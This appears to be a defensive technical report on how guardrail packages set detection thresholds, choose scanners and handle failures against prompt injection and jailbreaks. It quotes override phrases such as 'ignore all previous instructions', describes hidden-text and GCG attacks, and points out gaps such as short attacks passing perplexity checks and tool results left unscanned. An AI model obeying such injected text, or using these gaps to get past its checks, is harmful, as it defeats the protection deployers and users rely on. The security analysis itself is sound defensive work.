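# Default thresholds and settings in LLM guardrail packages

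## What does a guardrail package decide for the people who install it?

A guardrail package is a software library that checks a language model's input and output and can block or alter either. Companies put one between their users and a model because the model reads the company's instructions, the user's message and any web page it has fetched as one run of text, so anyone who can write into that text can try to steer the model. The main packages are free to install, and a developer can add one to an application in a few lines of code.

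Those few lines put into effect many decisions made by the maintainer, the person or company that writes and releases the package. The maintainer has chosen how suspicious a text must look before a check fires, which checks run, and what happens next. The deployer, the developer or organisation that installs the package, can change nearly all of these choices. The defaults are the values that apply when the deployer changes nothing.

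Guardrail packages screen for many things, including personal data and toxic language, but their checks against attackers look for prompt injection and jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in the model's input so that the model follows them instead of the developer's or the user's. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* defines a jailbreak as manipulating a model into bypassing its safety measures and producing restricted or harmful content. An injection can come directly from the user or indirectly, through something the model reads. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a PDF in which white-on-white text near the end instructs the model to send private keys to an attacker.

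Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, and maintainers distinguish them differently, so a deployer cannot tell from a check's name which attacks it will stop. Protect AI, a security company, warns in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that its injection detector does not catch jailbreaks. Guardrails AI lists its "Prompt Injection Detector" under jailbreaking.

### The five main packages

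Protect AI describes its toolkit, LLM Guard, as "ready to use out-of-the-box" on the *LLM Guard* home page. In a review on AppSec Santa, also titled *LLM Guard*, Cankurt counts 15 checks for prompts and 20 for responses, and lists v0.3.16, from May 2025, as the last release. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI that July (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). The code repository became read-only on July 9, 2026, according to Ben in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post on the blog of Grepture, which sells a competing product. The package still installs, so anyone who adds it to an application now gets defaults that no maintainer will revise.

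NVIDIA maintains NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that coordinates checks on content safety, topic, personal data and jailbreaks. The company Guardrails AI has a library of the same name and runs a Hub of ready-made checks, which deployers combine into "Guards" for input and output. OpenAI maintains OpenAI Guardrails, still labelled a preview, which replaces the ordinary OpenAI client in an application's code and checks each call. Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025 for agents, meaning models that browse, write code and use tools. It combines PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that checks for jailbreak phrasing, with AlignmentCheck, a larger model that audits the agent's reasoning, and CodeShield, which checks for insecure code.

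NVIDIA calls a single check a "rail", Guardrails AI calls it a "validator", OpenAI calls it a "guardrail", and LLM Guard calls it a "scanner". This report uses "scanner" for all of them.

### One message on its way through

Suppose an application uses LLM Guard, and a user types a request to ignore all earlier instructions and print the administrator's password. The application passes the text to the prompt-injection scanner before sending anything to the model. The scanner uses a detector, which is the model or rule that classifies the text. Here the detector is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, that Protect AI trained further to classify text as harmless or as an injection.

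The detector turns the text into a score. In Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, PromptGuard 2 gives "Hello, world!" a score of 0.001 and a request that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions" a score of 1.000. Real traffic is rarely this clear. Cloudflare's injection check uses a scale from 1 to 99, with low numbers for likely attacks. Cloudflare says it returns a score because a creative-writing request can look like an injection without being one. Somebody still has to choose the score at which text is treated as an attack.

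The scanner compares a prompt's risk score with a threshold, which is 0.5 in the usage example in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*. It then gives the application the text (cleaned up if the scanner does any cleaning), a true-or-false flag for whether the text passed, and the risk score. Nothing is blocked until the application's own code reads the flag and acts on it. In the short program that Cankurt prints, the code raises an error, so the model never receives the prompt. OpenAI's package blocks the call itself by default, raising an exception when there is a violation, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*.

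### What the maintainer has settled in advance

Each step on that path has a setting. The maintainer usually chooses both the threshold and the detector that produces the score, and the threshold means little without the detector. The validator in Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) uses another language model, rather than its own classifier, to rate the prompt. That model is GPT-3.5 Turbo unless the deployer names a different one.

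OpenAI lists eight built-in checks for its guardrail package, but an application runs only those named in its configuration file. The sample file in OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a page without a date or version number, includes only a URL filter, moderation for hate and violence, and a search for email addresses and phone numbers in the output, so it leaves out the jailbreak check.

Scanners also differ in which text they read. A scanner may read all or part of the user's message, a fetched document, the result of a tool call or the model's answer. PromptGuard 2 reads up to 512 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments. If the code that calls the scanner doesn't split a long document, the scanner may not read an attack on the third page.

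When a scanner detects a problem, the package can block the text or respond in other ways. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* lists seven options, including asking the model to try again, replacing the offending words, returning nothing, raising an error, and "noop", which logs the failure and returns the text unchanged. OpenAI's package has a milder default for agents than for ordinary calls. It rejects the offending tool call or its output but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user.

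The last setting determines whether a package lets text through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed) when a check cannot run. OpenAI's package fails open by default. This default is named "Fail-Safe Mode". If a check cannot run because, for example, the configuration contains an invalid model name, the package reports that no violation occurred, just as it does for a clean message.

### Three places where a default can sit

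People speak of "the default" as if there were one. There are at least three kinds, and they can disagree.

A guardrail package can supply a default value in three places. The first is the code, where the default applies if the deployer passes no value. The second is a documentation example, where deployers copy the value with the rest of the snippet, often without noticing that it was a choice. The third is a configuration file, where a setup tool writes the value for the deployer.

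In Guardrails AI's injection validator, the response to a detected attack depends on which documentation example the deployer copies. In the version dated October 2025, the code default for a failed check is "noop", which logs the attack and returns the prompt unchanged. The installation snippet at the top of the validator's page names only the validator, so a deployer who copies it gets that default. A longer usage example further down the page sets the action to "exception", which stops the application. Both examples use the same detector and the same threshold of 0.8.

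Setup tools matter because maintainers send people to them. OpenAI tells readers of its code repository that most users can simply follow the guided configuration in the Guardrails Wizard, which lets them build the configuration file without writing code. If most users do so, the Wizard's choices end up in more applications than the values in the code. NVIDIA's NeMo Platform automatically creates three configurations. According to NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations*, the one named `default` is intended for development and comparisons and applies no safety checks, so a deployer who chose it for its name would get no protection from it.

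### What a threshold does to the error rates

A scanner can go wrong in two ways, by missing an attack or by flagging a harmless text. Three ratios describe how often it does:

- detection rate = flagged attacks ÷ all attacks (also called recall or true-positive rate)
- false-positive rate = flagged harmless texts ÷ all harmless texts
- precision = flagged attacks ÷ all flagged texts

The first two together make up the operating point. Write *s* for a text's score and *t* for the threshold, on a scale where high scores mean danger. Then the operating point is the pair

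D(t) = P(s > t | attack) and F(t) = P(s > t | harmless).

Raising *t* can only lower these numbers or leave them unchanged, because any text that scores above the higher threshold also scores above the lower one. Reducing false alarms this way therefore means missing more attacks, unless no attack scores between the two thresholds. Reducing both errors at once requires a better detector. The size of the trade-off varies; NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reported in July 2026 that raising its own jailbreak detector's threshold from 0.65 to 0.95 cut the false-positive rate from 2.7% to 2.1% and the detection rate from 92.5% to 91.2%.

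Both probabilities also depend on which attacks and harmless texts the scanner receives, so they can change even when the threshold stays at 0.5. Protect AI reports a precision of 99.92% for its detector on the evaluation set used during training, and 91.59% on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. The corresponding false-positive rates work out at roughly 0.1% and 9%. Protect AI mentions no change of threshold between the two tests. It also advises against running the detector on system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, because the detector flags harmless ones.

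For the same reason, setting two different detectors to the same threshold does not make them comparable. When Chennabasappa and colleagues compared PromptGuard 2 with its competitors, they chose a separate threshold for each detector so that false alarms reduced the protected agent's usefulness by 3% in every case.

### Why most alarms can be false

Precision depends on one more quantity, the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is an attack. With *b* for the base rate,

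precision = b·D ÷ (b·D + (1 − b)·F).

When attacks are rare, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Take an invented application that receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and compare a low threshold with a high one:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 0.1% |
| Attacks caught | 90 | 60 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 40 |
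| False alarms | 2,997 | about 100 |
| Precision | 2.9% | about 37.5% |

At the low threshold, 97% of the alarms are false, even though the scanner catches nine attacks in ten and clears 97 of every 100 harmless messages. This effect is hard to see in test sets because they tend to contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Protect AI's published figures are consistent only if about half of its 20,000 test prompts were injections. If only one message in a thousand were an attack and both error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 91.59% to about 1%.

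Which column is better depends on what the application does. Going from the high threshold to the low one catches 30 more attacks but adds about 2,900 false alarms, or about 97 per extra attack caught. A shop whose chatbot only answers delivery questions and can't access anything worth stealing would probably reject that trade, since each false alarm turns away a customer with an ordinary question. A company whose agent reads incoming email and can make payments might gladly accept it, especially if an alarm only sends the message to staff for review. It may hesitate if an alarm stops the agent's work. A maintainer who ships one default threshold picks a column for both businesses without knowing their base rates or how much harm a missed attack would do to either.

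## How do maintainers choose the score thresholds?

Maintainers publish their thresholds more often than they explain them. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* reference page gives the fullest explanation, with a few lines on how the company arrived at 89.79 for one check and 1845.65 for another. Guardrails AI's *Detect Jailbreak* (2024) sets a threshold of 0.9 without explaining it. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* uses 0.7 in a sample configuration, also without explanation, and the same number appears in the sample output of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*. Meta's *Prompt Guard Scanner Tutorial* shows deployers how to turn on LlamaFirewall's classifier but doesn't show a threshold.

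| Package and scanner | Threshold | What the score is | Kind of default | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, length per perplexity | 89.79 | Length of the text divided by its perplexity | Documented default, also in the sample configuration file | Undated documentation |
| NeMo Guardrails, prefix and suffix perplexity | 1845.65 | Perplexity of the start or end of the text | Documented default, also in the sample configuration file | Undated documentation |
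| Guardrails AI, DetectJailbreak | 0.9 | Classifier's score, 0 to 1 | Code default | September 2024 |
| Guardrails AI, PromptInjectionDetector (community-written) | 0.8 | Rating from a judge model, 0 to 1 | Code default | October 2025 |
| OpenAI Guardrails, Jailbreak | 0.7 | Confidence from a judge model, 0 to 1 | Documentation example | Undated documentation |
| OpenAI Guardrails, Prompt Injection Detection | 0.7 | Confidence score, 0 to 1 | Sample output in the documentation | Undated documentation |
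| LLM Guard, PromptInjection | 0.5 | Classifier's probability | Documentation example | 0.3.12 (April 2024) or later |
| LlamaFirewall, PromptGuard 2 | Not given in the tutorial | Classifier's probability | Supplied by the package | Undated documentation |

The 0.5 threshold for LLM Guard comes from Protect AI's usage example. If a deployer doesn't set the threshold, the package uses the default in its code, which may be different.

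The LlamaFirewall tutorial doesn't help readers guess the missing threshold. Its script runs two attacks and five harmless strings through the scanner. Both attacks score above 0.9999 and all the harmless strings score 0.0, so almost any threshold would have produced the same verdicts. The zeros are odd, because PromptGuard 2 gives "Hello, world!" a score of 0.001 in Meta's model card. Perhaps the package reports zero for any text it allows. If so, a deployer adjusting the threshold couldn't tell from these results how close a harmless text had come to it.

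### Probabilities, opinions and ratios

The table mixes three kinds of quantity, so nobody can use it to rank the packages by strictness.

A classifier such as the one in LLM Guard produces two raw numbers for each text, one for "attack" and one for "harmless". A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into two probabilities that add up to 1:

p(attack) = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^h),

where *a* and *h* are the raw numbers. During training, the developer adjusts the model so that this probability rises on examples labelled as attacks and falls on the others. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested LLM Guard 0.3.15 alongside two other open-source detection tools, Vigil and Rebuff, and describe LLM Guard's score as a predicted probability that the input is malicious. The prediction reflects the examples in the training data, which may look little like a given deployer's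 traffic.

According to Protect AI's *Changelog*, LLM Guard's injection scanner has calculated the risk score it returns to the application "based on the defined threshold" since version 0.3.2, of November 2023. Version 0.3.16, of May 2025, changed how LLM Guard calculates risk scores, which Protect AI marked as a breaking change. A deployer who uses risk scores logged under one version to pick a threshold for another could therefore choose a poor one, even with the same detector and prompts.

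OpenAI's jailbreak check and the community-written validator in Guardrails AI's Hub use a judge, which is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess the text. The judge writes its score as part of its answer. In OpenAI's check, the answer has two fields, a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. A judge that writes a confidence of 0.7 is not necessarily right 70% of the time.

The judge's "confidence" score can be interpreted in two ways. In OpenAI's sample output for the prompt-injection check, a harmless call to a weather tool is "not flagged" and has a confidence of 0.1, so OpenAI evidently means the number as a degree of suspicion. A model could as easily use the number for its certainty in its verdict, flagged or not, and output 0.95 for the same call.

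A judge also has to read the attacker's words, so the attacker can try to influence the score. Gakh and Bahsi found a way to evade the judge in Rebuff and proposed a fix.

Guardrails differ on whether a score equal to the threshold fails, which matters when a judge answers in round numbers. The community-written validator fails a prompt only if its score is above 0.8, so a prompt rated exactly 0.8 passes. OpenAI defines its threshold as the minimum confidence that triggers the check, so a conversation rated exactly 0.7 is a violation.

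NeMo Guardrails' two heuristics involve neither a probability of attack nor an opinion. They use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it) ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Random characters score higher than fluent English. The minimum is 1, for text that the model predicts perfectly, and there is no maximum, so a threshold of 1845.65 is possible. The value depends on the model used to calculate it. NVIDIA uses `gpt2-large`, which OpenAI released in 2019, and anyone who switched to a newer model would have to work out both thresholds again.

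### Where 0.5 comes from

A two-class classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so "attack" is the more likely class exactly when its probability is above 0.5. A programmer who picks the more likely class is therefore using a threshold of 0.5, even if that number doesn't appear in the code.

Acting on the best guess makes sense under particular conditions. Let *p* be the probability that a text is an attack, *M* the cost of missing an attack and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Letting the text through costs *p·M* on average, and blocking it costs *(1 − p)·A*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

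p > A ÷ (A + M).

The threshold should be 0.5 only if a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a missed attack is nine times as harmful, the deployer should block anything that scores above 0.1.

That calculation needs the probability of an attack in the deployer's own traffic, but the classifier's probabilities reflect its training set. Suppose half the training texts were attacks, while only one in a thousand messages in the application is. Suppose also that the classifier's probabilities were accurate on the training mix, and that attacks look the same in both places, as do harmless texts. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack in the application are then 1/999 of the odds the classifier gives. A score of 0.5, which meant even odds in training, means a chance of about 0.1% in the application.

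With a half-and-half training set and a base rate of *b*, the threshold *t* that minimises the total cost satisfies

t ÷ (1 − t) = (A ÷ M) × (1 − b) ÷ b.

If one message in a thousand is an attack, 0.5 is the best threshold when a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold is 0.9 when a missed attack is 111 times as bad, and 0.999 when the two errors are equally bad. So 0.5 is a strict setting for an application that attackers rarely target, even though it is the midpoint of the scale.

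Real detectors don't satisfy these assumptions well enough for a deployer to calculate a threshold from the formula. Protect AI's detector raised far more false alarms on unfamiliar datasets than on its own evaluation set, so its probabilities can't have been accurate on both. The formula is still useful for showing how much information is missing when a maintainer ships 0.5, or any other threshold, without stating a base rate or how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed detection.

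### NVIDIA's 89.79 and 1845.65

NVIDIA offers its perplexity heuristics as a first filter. In its tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, the deployer adds them to a demonstration bot as a fast, low-cost alternative to having a language model check every message, and copies both thresholds into the bot's configuration file.

The first heuristic divides a text's length by its perplexity and treats the text as a jailbreak if the result is above 89.79. At a perplexity of 20, the heuristic flags a text of length 2,000, which has a ratio of 100, but passes one of length 200, which has a ratio of 10. It flags long, fluent texts, which makes sense if the jailbreaks are elaborate role-play scripts.

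To set the threshold, NVIDIA assembled jailbreaks from several public datasets, including AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat. For comparison it took harmless texts from the same datasets and added 1,000 examples from Dolly-15k, a general collection of instructions and responses. It then calculated the ratio for every text:

| Length ÷ perplexity | Jailbreaks | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter ends at | 12.90 | 0.46 |
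| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Highest quarter starts at | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Maximum | 1380.55 | 3418.62 |

The default is the mean ratio for jailbreaks. A few very high ratios raise that mean far above the median, so a threshold set at the mean misses more than half of the jailbreaks. NVIDIA reports that this threshold detects 31.19% of them, with a false-positive rate of 7.44%. In the hypothetical application with 100 attacks among 100,000 messages, it would catch 31 attacks and raise about 7,400 false alarms.

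The mean of the attack scores is a strange choice of threshold because it doesn't depend on how harmless texts score or how much harm either kind of error does. NVIDIA published the error rates it measured at the mean, which is more than most maintainers have done for their defaults, but it doesn't explain why it preferred those rates to others. Its table shows that a threshold of 47.32 would have caught half the jailbreaks but raised more false alarms. A threshold of 18.78 would have flagged a quarter of the harmless texts and caught between half and three quarters of the jailbreaks.

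No threshold would have made this a good detector. The text with the highest ratio in the collection was labelled "harmless", so any setting low enough to catch even one jailbreak would also have flagged that text. Some of the problem was in the data. NVIDIA's staff reviewed the false positives by hand and found a number of mislabelled examples, along with many prompts that resembled system prompts. NVIDIA concludes that the heuristic should generally be safe in applications that answer simple questions or answer from retrieved documents. That conclusion does not extend to applications whose users paste in long, well-written instructions.

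The second heuristic looks for the opposite kind of text, such as the strings produced by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). This automated method searches for a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply with a forbidden request when attached to it. The strings usually look like gibberish. In the tutorial, a request for a plan to steal from a charity ends in a jumble of word fragments and brackets, and the heuristics stop it without calling any language model.

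NVIDIA generated 50 prompts with GCG, calculated their perplexities and set the threshold at the second-lowest value, 1845.65. The heuristic measures the perplexity of the beginning and the end of a text separately and triggers if either exceeds the threshold. NVIDIA reports that the heuristic detects 49 of the 50 prompts, with a false-positive rate of 0.04% on the harmless texts from the first test.

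These numbers are much better, and the low false-positive rate is evidence that ordinary English seldom looks like GCG output. The detection rate is less informative, because NVIDIA measured it on the same 50 prompts it had used to set the threshold. Setting the threshold at the second-lowest of 50 values more or less guarantees detecting 49 of the 50 prompts. The expected rate for new prompts generated in the same way is 1 − 2/51, or about 96%. The 49 out of 50 result doesn't apply to attacks written in normal sentences.

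Neither heuristic catches short attacks. Perplexity is never below 1, so the ratio of length to perplexity cannot exceed the length, and a text shorter than 90 characters cannot reach 89.79. The prefix and suffix check runs only on texts of more than 20 words. The first attack in Meta's tutorial is "Ignore all previous instructions.", which PromptGuard 2 scores at 0.9999. In NeMo Guardrails, neither heuristic would flag it at the default thresholds, whatever perplexity `gpt2-large` assigned to it.

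NVIDIA built both heuristics for English. It warns that they will produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on code, and gives no alternative thresholds for those inputs.

### LLM Guard's changes to reduce false positives

Protect AI has not published a derivation of this kind for LLM Guard, but the changelog shows what its developers were trying to fix. Between September 2023 and May 2024, six entries gave false positives as the reason for a change or as the fault corrected:

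| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 0.2.0 (September 2023) | Fixed false positives in the malicious-URL scanner |
| 0.2.0 | Removed URLs from the personal-data scanner's list of things to find |
| 0.2.1 (September 2023) | Replaced the prompt-injection detector with one that "produces less false-positives" |
| 0.2.1 | Made the code scanner pick out code snippets from Markdown formatting |
| 0.3.13 (May 2024) | Raised the threshold of the Gibberish scanner |
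| 0.3.13 | Improved the scanner that bans code, so that it fires less often on harmless text |

Only the entry for Gibberish, a scanner that looks for meaningless text, involves a threshold. Protect AI also let deployers choose which of the detector's labels count, because the scanner was flagging "mild gibberish" too often. In the other five cases, the developers changed the detector, how the scanner picks out text, or the list of things it searches for. These fixes are more promising than changing a threshold because they don't necessarily let more violations through.

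Protect AI replaced the prompt-injection detector four times in about seven months, in releases 0.2.1, 0.3.1, 0.3.3 and 0.3.12. The changelog doesn't mention a new threshold for the scanner in any of those releases, so each replacement could have changed how often the scanner flagged safe prompts or missed injections. Protect AI gives "better accuracy" as the reason for the last replacement, which could mean fewer false positives, fewer missed injections or both.

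Meta dealt with false positives in a similar way. The first version of PromptGuard was meant to detect any attempt to divert a model from its task. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that this caused "excessive false positives" when the classifier had no information about the user's intentions or the application's purpose, so they restricted PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques. They also changed the training data and objective. They tested the result at a fixed false-positive rate of 1% to measure detection at a level of false alarms acceptable in production. On Meta's private set of English prompts, the first version detected 21.2% of attacks at that rate and the larger PromptGuard 2 model detected 97.5%.

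Choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate and then finding the threshold that produces it is easier to defend than taking a mean or accepting 0.5. But this method requires harmless text that resembles the deployer's traffic, and a maintainer doesn't have that for every deployer. A threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on Meta's prompts might give 5% on a law firm's.

### OpenAI's 0.7

In OpenAI's list of parameters for the jailbreak check, `confidence_threshold` is marked "required" and has no default, while other settings do have one, such as ten turns of conversation for the judge to read. The value 0.7 comes from the sample configuration above the list, so it isn't strictly a default, but a deployer with no data of their own will probably use it.

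OpenAI does not always distinguish a default from a sample value. It labels `gpt-4.1-mini` "default" in its table of benchmark results, but the judge model is a required parameter, and `gpt-4.1-mini` is only the value used in the sample configuration.

OpenAI's benchmark doesn't explain the choice of 0.7 either, because it includes no results at that threshold. OpenAI drew 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreaks, from a pool of public attack datasets and synthetic harmless dialogues. It reports each judge's precision at detection rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, and the share of attacks each judge detects at a 1% false-positive rate. A deployer who copies 0.7 from the sample therefore can't tell from the benchmark what detection and false-positive rates to expect.

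The results suggest that the exact threshold may matter little with the sample judge. The precision of `gpt-4.1-mini` is 0.968 at detection rates of both 80% and 90%, but drops to 0.500 at 95%, the precision a check would get by flagging every conversation in this sample. Most likely, the judge uses only a few confidence values, so many conversations get the same one. Moving the threshold would then change the results only when it crosses one of those values, and would affect many conversations at once.

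At a false-positive rate of 1%, `gpt-4.1-mini` detects none of the attacks, which fits this reading. Presumably, more than 1% of the harmless conversations received the judge's highest confidence, so raising the threshold enough to bring false alarms down to 1% would also eliminate every detection. The precision figure implies a false-positive rate of roughly 3% at a detection rate of about 90%.

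The larger `gpt-4.1` detected all the attacks at the 1% rate. If a deployer changes the judge but keeps the same threshold, the check could behave very differently. Protect AI's users faced the same risk when the company replaced their detector.

### What pushes a maintainer one way or the other

A common-sense explanation is that maintainers raise thresholds and narrow what their detectors cover because they hear mostly about false positives. A customer notices immediately when an ordinary question is blocked, and the deployer may well report it to the maintainer. A missed attack can go unnoticed because the scanner classifies it as harmless.

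LLM Guard's changelog fits that account. It has six entries about false positives and only one that clearly describes fixing a missed detection, a GitHub token that the secrets scanner had failed to look for in version 0.2.1. No entry records a lower threshold. Meta's decision to narrow PromptGuard is also consistent with that account.

But users also ask for more detection. In *NEW to LLM Guard*, the post that introduced the second version of its injection detector, Protect AI says that daily questions and feedback in its Slack channel helped it learn quickly about the detector's shortcomings. Many people had asked for better jailbreak detection. Protect AI declined and removed most jailbreaks from the training data, because it thought jailbreaks needed a separate detector. This narrowed the detector's scope for a reason unrelated to complaints about false alarms.

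Lakera, a security company, departs from the expected pattern more directly. Its AI Guardrails product has four threshold levels, from L1 ("Lenient"), with very few if any false positives, to L4 ("Paranoid"), with more false positives but very few misses. The default is L4. A company that sells protection may worry more that a prospective customer will try a few attacks and see one succeed, though Lakera's description of the levels doesn't give a reason for the default. NVIDIA's 7.44% is also hard to reconcile with strong pressure to avoid false alarms.

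A simpler reason maintainers might hear more about false positives is that there are more of them. At the low threshold in the invented application, the scanner raised 2,997 false alarms and missed ten attacks. Even if deployers noticed and reported every error, maintainers would receive about 300 reports of false alarms for each report of a missed attack. The changelog would look much the same under either explanation.

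The idea that complaints push thresholds upwards remains a hypothesis, because neither Protect AI's changelog nor its post connects a particular threshold to particular complaints. Testing it would mean sorting the reports in each package's issue tracker by type of error and comparing their dates with when maintainers changed a threshold or detector.

There is clearer evidence that speed influenced the defaults, mostly the choice of detector. OpenAI's sample configuration uses `gpt-4.1-mini`, which took about 1.5 seconds for a typical check in OpenAI's tests, compared with about 3 seconds for `gpt-4.1`. OpenAI also leaves the judge's written reasoning off by default, which reduced the median delay by 40% on average and, according to OpenAI, maintained detection performance.

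Protect AI accepted a loss of accuracy for the same purpose. From version 0.3.12, the server edition of LLM Guard used lighter models than the Python library, for faster results "with a bit lower accuracy". Deployers who wanted the full models had to build the server from source. Two deployers with the same release and threshold could therefore get different verdicts on the same prompt if one used the server and the other used the Python library.

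## Which checks run, and on which text, if nobody changes the settings?

Installing a guardrail package rarely turns on any checks. In NeMo Guardrails, OpenAI Guardrails and the Python libraries of LLM Guard and Guardrails AI, the deployer has to name each scanner in a file or in code. A deployer who makes no choices of their own therefore gets whatever is in the example they copied, and these examples seldom cover the text that a tool returns to the model:

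| Example or ready-made set | User input | Model output | Tool calls and results | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, jailbreak tutorial | Perplexity heuristics | Self-check by a language model | None | Undated documentation |
| NeMo Platform, `default` configuration | None | None | None | Undated documentation |
| LLM Guard, prompt-injection example | Injection detector | None | None | 0.3.12 (April 2024) or later |
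| OpenAI Guardrails, sample file | URL filter, moderation | Search for email addresses and phone numbers | None | Undated documentation |
| LlamaFirewall, first example | PromptGuard 2 | None | None | 1.0.3 |
| LlamaFirewall, `CHAT_BOT` set | Injection scanner, also on system messages | None | None | Undated documentation |
| LlamaFirewall, `CODING_ASSISTANT` set | None | CodeShield | CodeShield | Undated documentation |

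### NeMo Guardrails

A NeMo Guardrails deployer lists the checks in `config.yml`. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference*, which describes version 0.22 or later, the lists of input rails and output rails are both empty by default. The perplexity thresholds for the jailbreak heuristics have default values even when the heuristics are off, so an application can have NVIDIA's thresholds in place without running a jailbreak check.

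NVIDIA's own complete example configuration file gives the address of a jailbreak-detection service, but its only input rail is a content-safety check. A rail runs only if the file lists it, so an application using this file would never call the jailbreak service.

The same example enables streaming, which sends the answer to the user in pieces while the model is still generating it. By default, NeMo Guardrails sends each piece before applying the output rails. The content-safety check on the output still runs, but the user may already have read the text it flags.

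NeMo Guardrails can also check tool calls and their results, though the names of these rails are confusing: `tool_output` rails check the calls that the model makes, and `tool_input` rails check the results that come back. Both lists are empty by default, and both kinds of rail run only on the IORails engine. Each list accepts only one built-in check, so a deployer can't apply the jailbreak heuristics to a fetched web page by adding them to `tool_input`.

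The demonstration bot in NVIDIA's jailbreak tutorial begins with one input rail, which uses a language model to judge whether the user's message is safe. After the deployer adds the perplexity heuristics, NVIDIA's sample log for a harmless question shows the heuristics and an output check running, but not the original input check. NVIDIA may have meant the heuristics to replace it, but a deployer who expected both to run would have only the heuristics checking input.

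On the NeMo Platform, a request that doesn't name a configuration uses `default`, which checks nothing. Deployers can choose another fallback through an environment variable. One of the ready-made alternatives, `content-safety`, checks user input and model output.

Red Hat includes NeMo Guardrails in its OpenShift AI product and provides its own quickstart in *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*. The quickstart turns on two input checks, one for personal data and one for patterns such as "password", "secret" and "token". It has no check for injections or jailbreaks. Developers can check retrieved documents or tool results by sending them to a separate endpoint, but they have to write that step themselves.

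### LLM Guard

LLM Guard's library takes a list of scanners as an argument. In the call Ben gives as typical, the application passes four scanners (for personal data, secrets, prompt injection and toxicity) along with the user's prompt. The library scans only the text it receives, so if the application also reads web pages, its developer has to write another call to scan those.

Protect AI says injections are particularly potent in retrieved documents, web pages and incoming emails. But it describes its injection scanner as "designed to work with user inputs", so the scanner may work less well on these sources, even if a developer adds the extra call needed to scan them.

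The server edition comes closer to having a default set. According to Protect AI's *API*, it reads its scanners from a file, `config/scanners.yml`, and runs them in the order listed. The start command in Protect AI's *API Deployment* points to that file, so a deployer who follows the instructions runs Protect AI's selection. By default, the server runs every scanner on the list, even after one has failed the prompt. Protect AI recommends changing this to save time, and the change does not affect whether a prompt passes overall. Since version 0.3.14 (June 2024), an application can also tell the server to skip particular scanners for a request, according to Protect AI's changelog.

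LLM Guard's online demo gives a different impression of the default. Its code on Hugging Face, from April 2024 or later, selects all 14 of the prompt scanners it lists, including ones for gibberish, competitors' names and negative sentiment.

### OpenAI Guardrails

OpenAI divides the configuration file into three stages. Preflight checks run before the call to the model, input checks run at the same time as the call, and output checks run on the answer. OpenAI's sample file has no preflight stage, so its URL filter and moderation check run while the model is already processing the message. They can still keep the answer from the user. A deployer who wants to remove personal data before it reaches the model needs to add a preflight stage.

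For agents, OpenAI's `GuardrailAgent` class applies the checks in the file at fixed points. Prompt-injection detection runs before and after each tool call and tests whether the tool's action fits what the user asked for. The other checks, including the jailbreak check, run only on the agent's input and output. If the agent fetches a web page full of jailbreak phrasing, the jailbreak check doesn't run on that page. With the sample file, no check does, because the file leaves out prompt-injection detection.

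### LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall can assign scanners to five kinds of message: user, system, tool, assistant and memory. The first example in Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, repeated on the download page for version 1.0.3, runs PromptGuard 2 on user messages and leaves the other four kinds unchecked. The example on the project's home page also checks system messages. Meta says a demonstration agent that searches the web applies PromptGuard 2 to user messages and tool input. All of these examples specify their scanners instead of relying on the package's defaults.

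The first example leaves out the message type an agent most needs checked. Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate LlamaFirewall with a travel-planning agent that reads a review site where an attacker has hidden instructions. PromptGuard 2 scans the page and, if it detects the injection, keeps the text from the agent. If PromptGuard 2 misses it, AlignmentCheck should halt the agent when it turns from planning the trip to collecting the user's chat history. An application built from the first example would have neither protection, because PromptGuard 2 would read only the user's request and AlignmentCheck wouldn't be running. Meta's second example runs AlignmentCheck, but without PromptGuard 2, and the deployer needs an account key from Together, an outside company.

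Meta also defines the two ready-made sets in the table. `CODING_ASSISTANT` checks code for security flaws and doesn't look for prompt injections, although Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend all three scanners against attackers who trick a coding agent into writing malicious code. Meta's *Adding a Custom Use Case*, which describes both sets, may predate the public release. Its sample code imports LlamaFirewall from the folder `llamafirewall_pre_oss` and uses the name `PROMPT_INJECTION` for the injection scanner that the other guides call `PROMPT_GUARD`. The sets may have changed since, so deployers should check their contents in the installed version.

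### Settings that change the error rates at the same threshold

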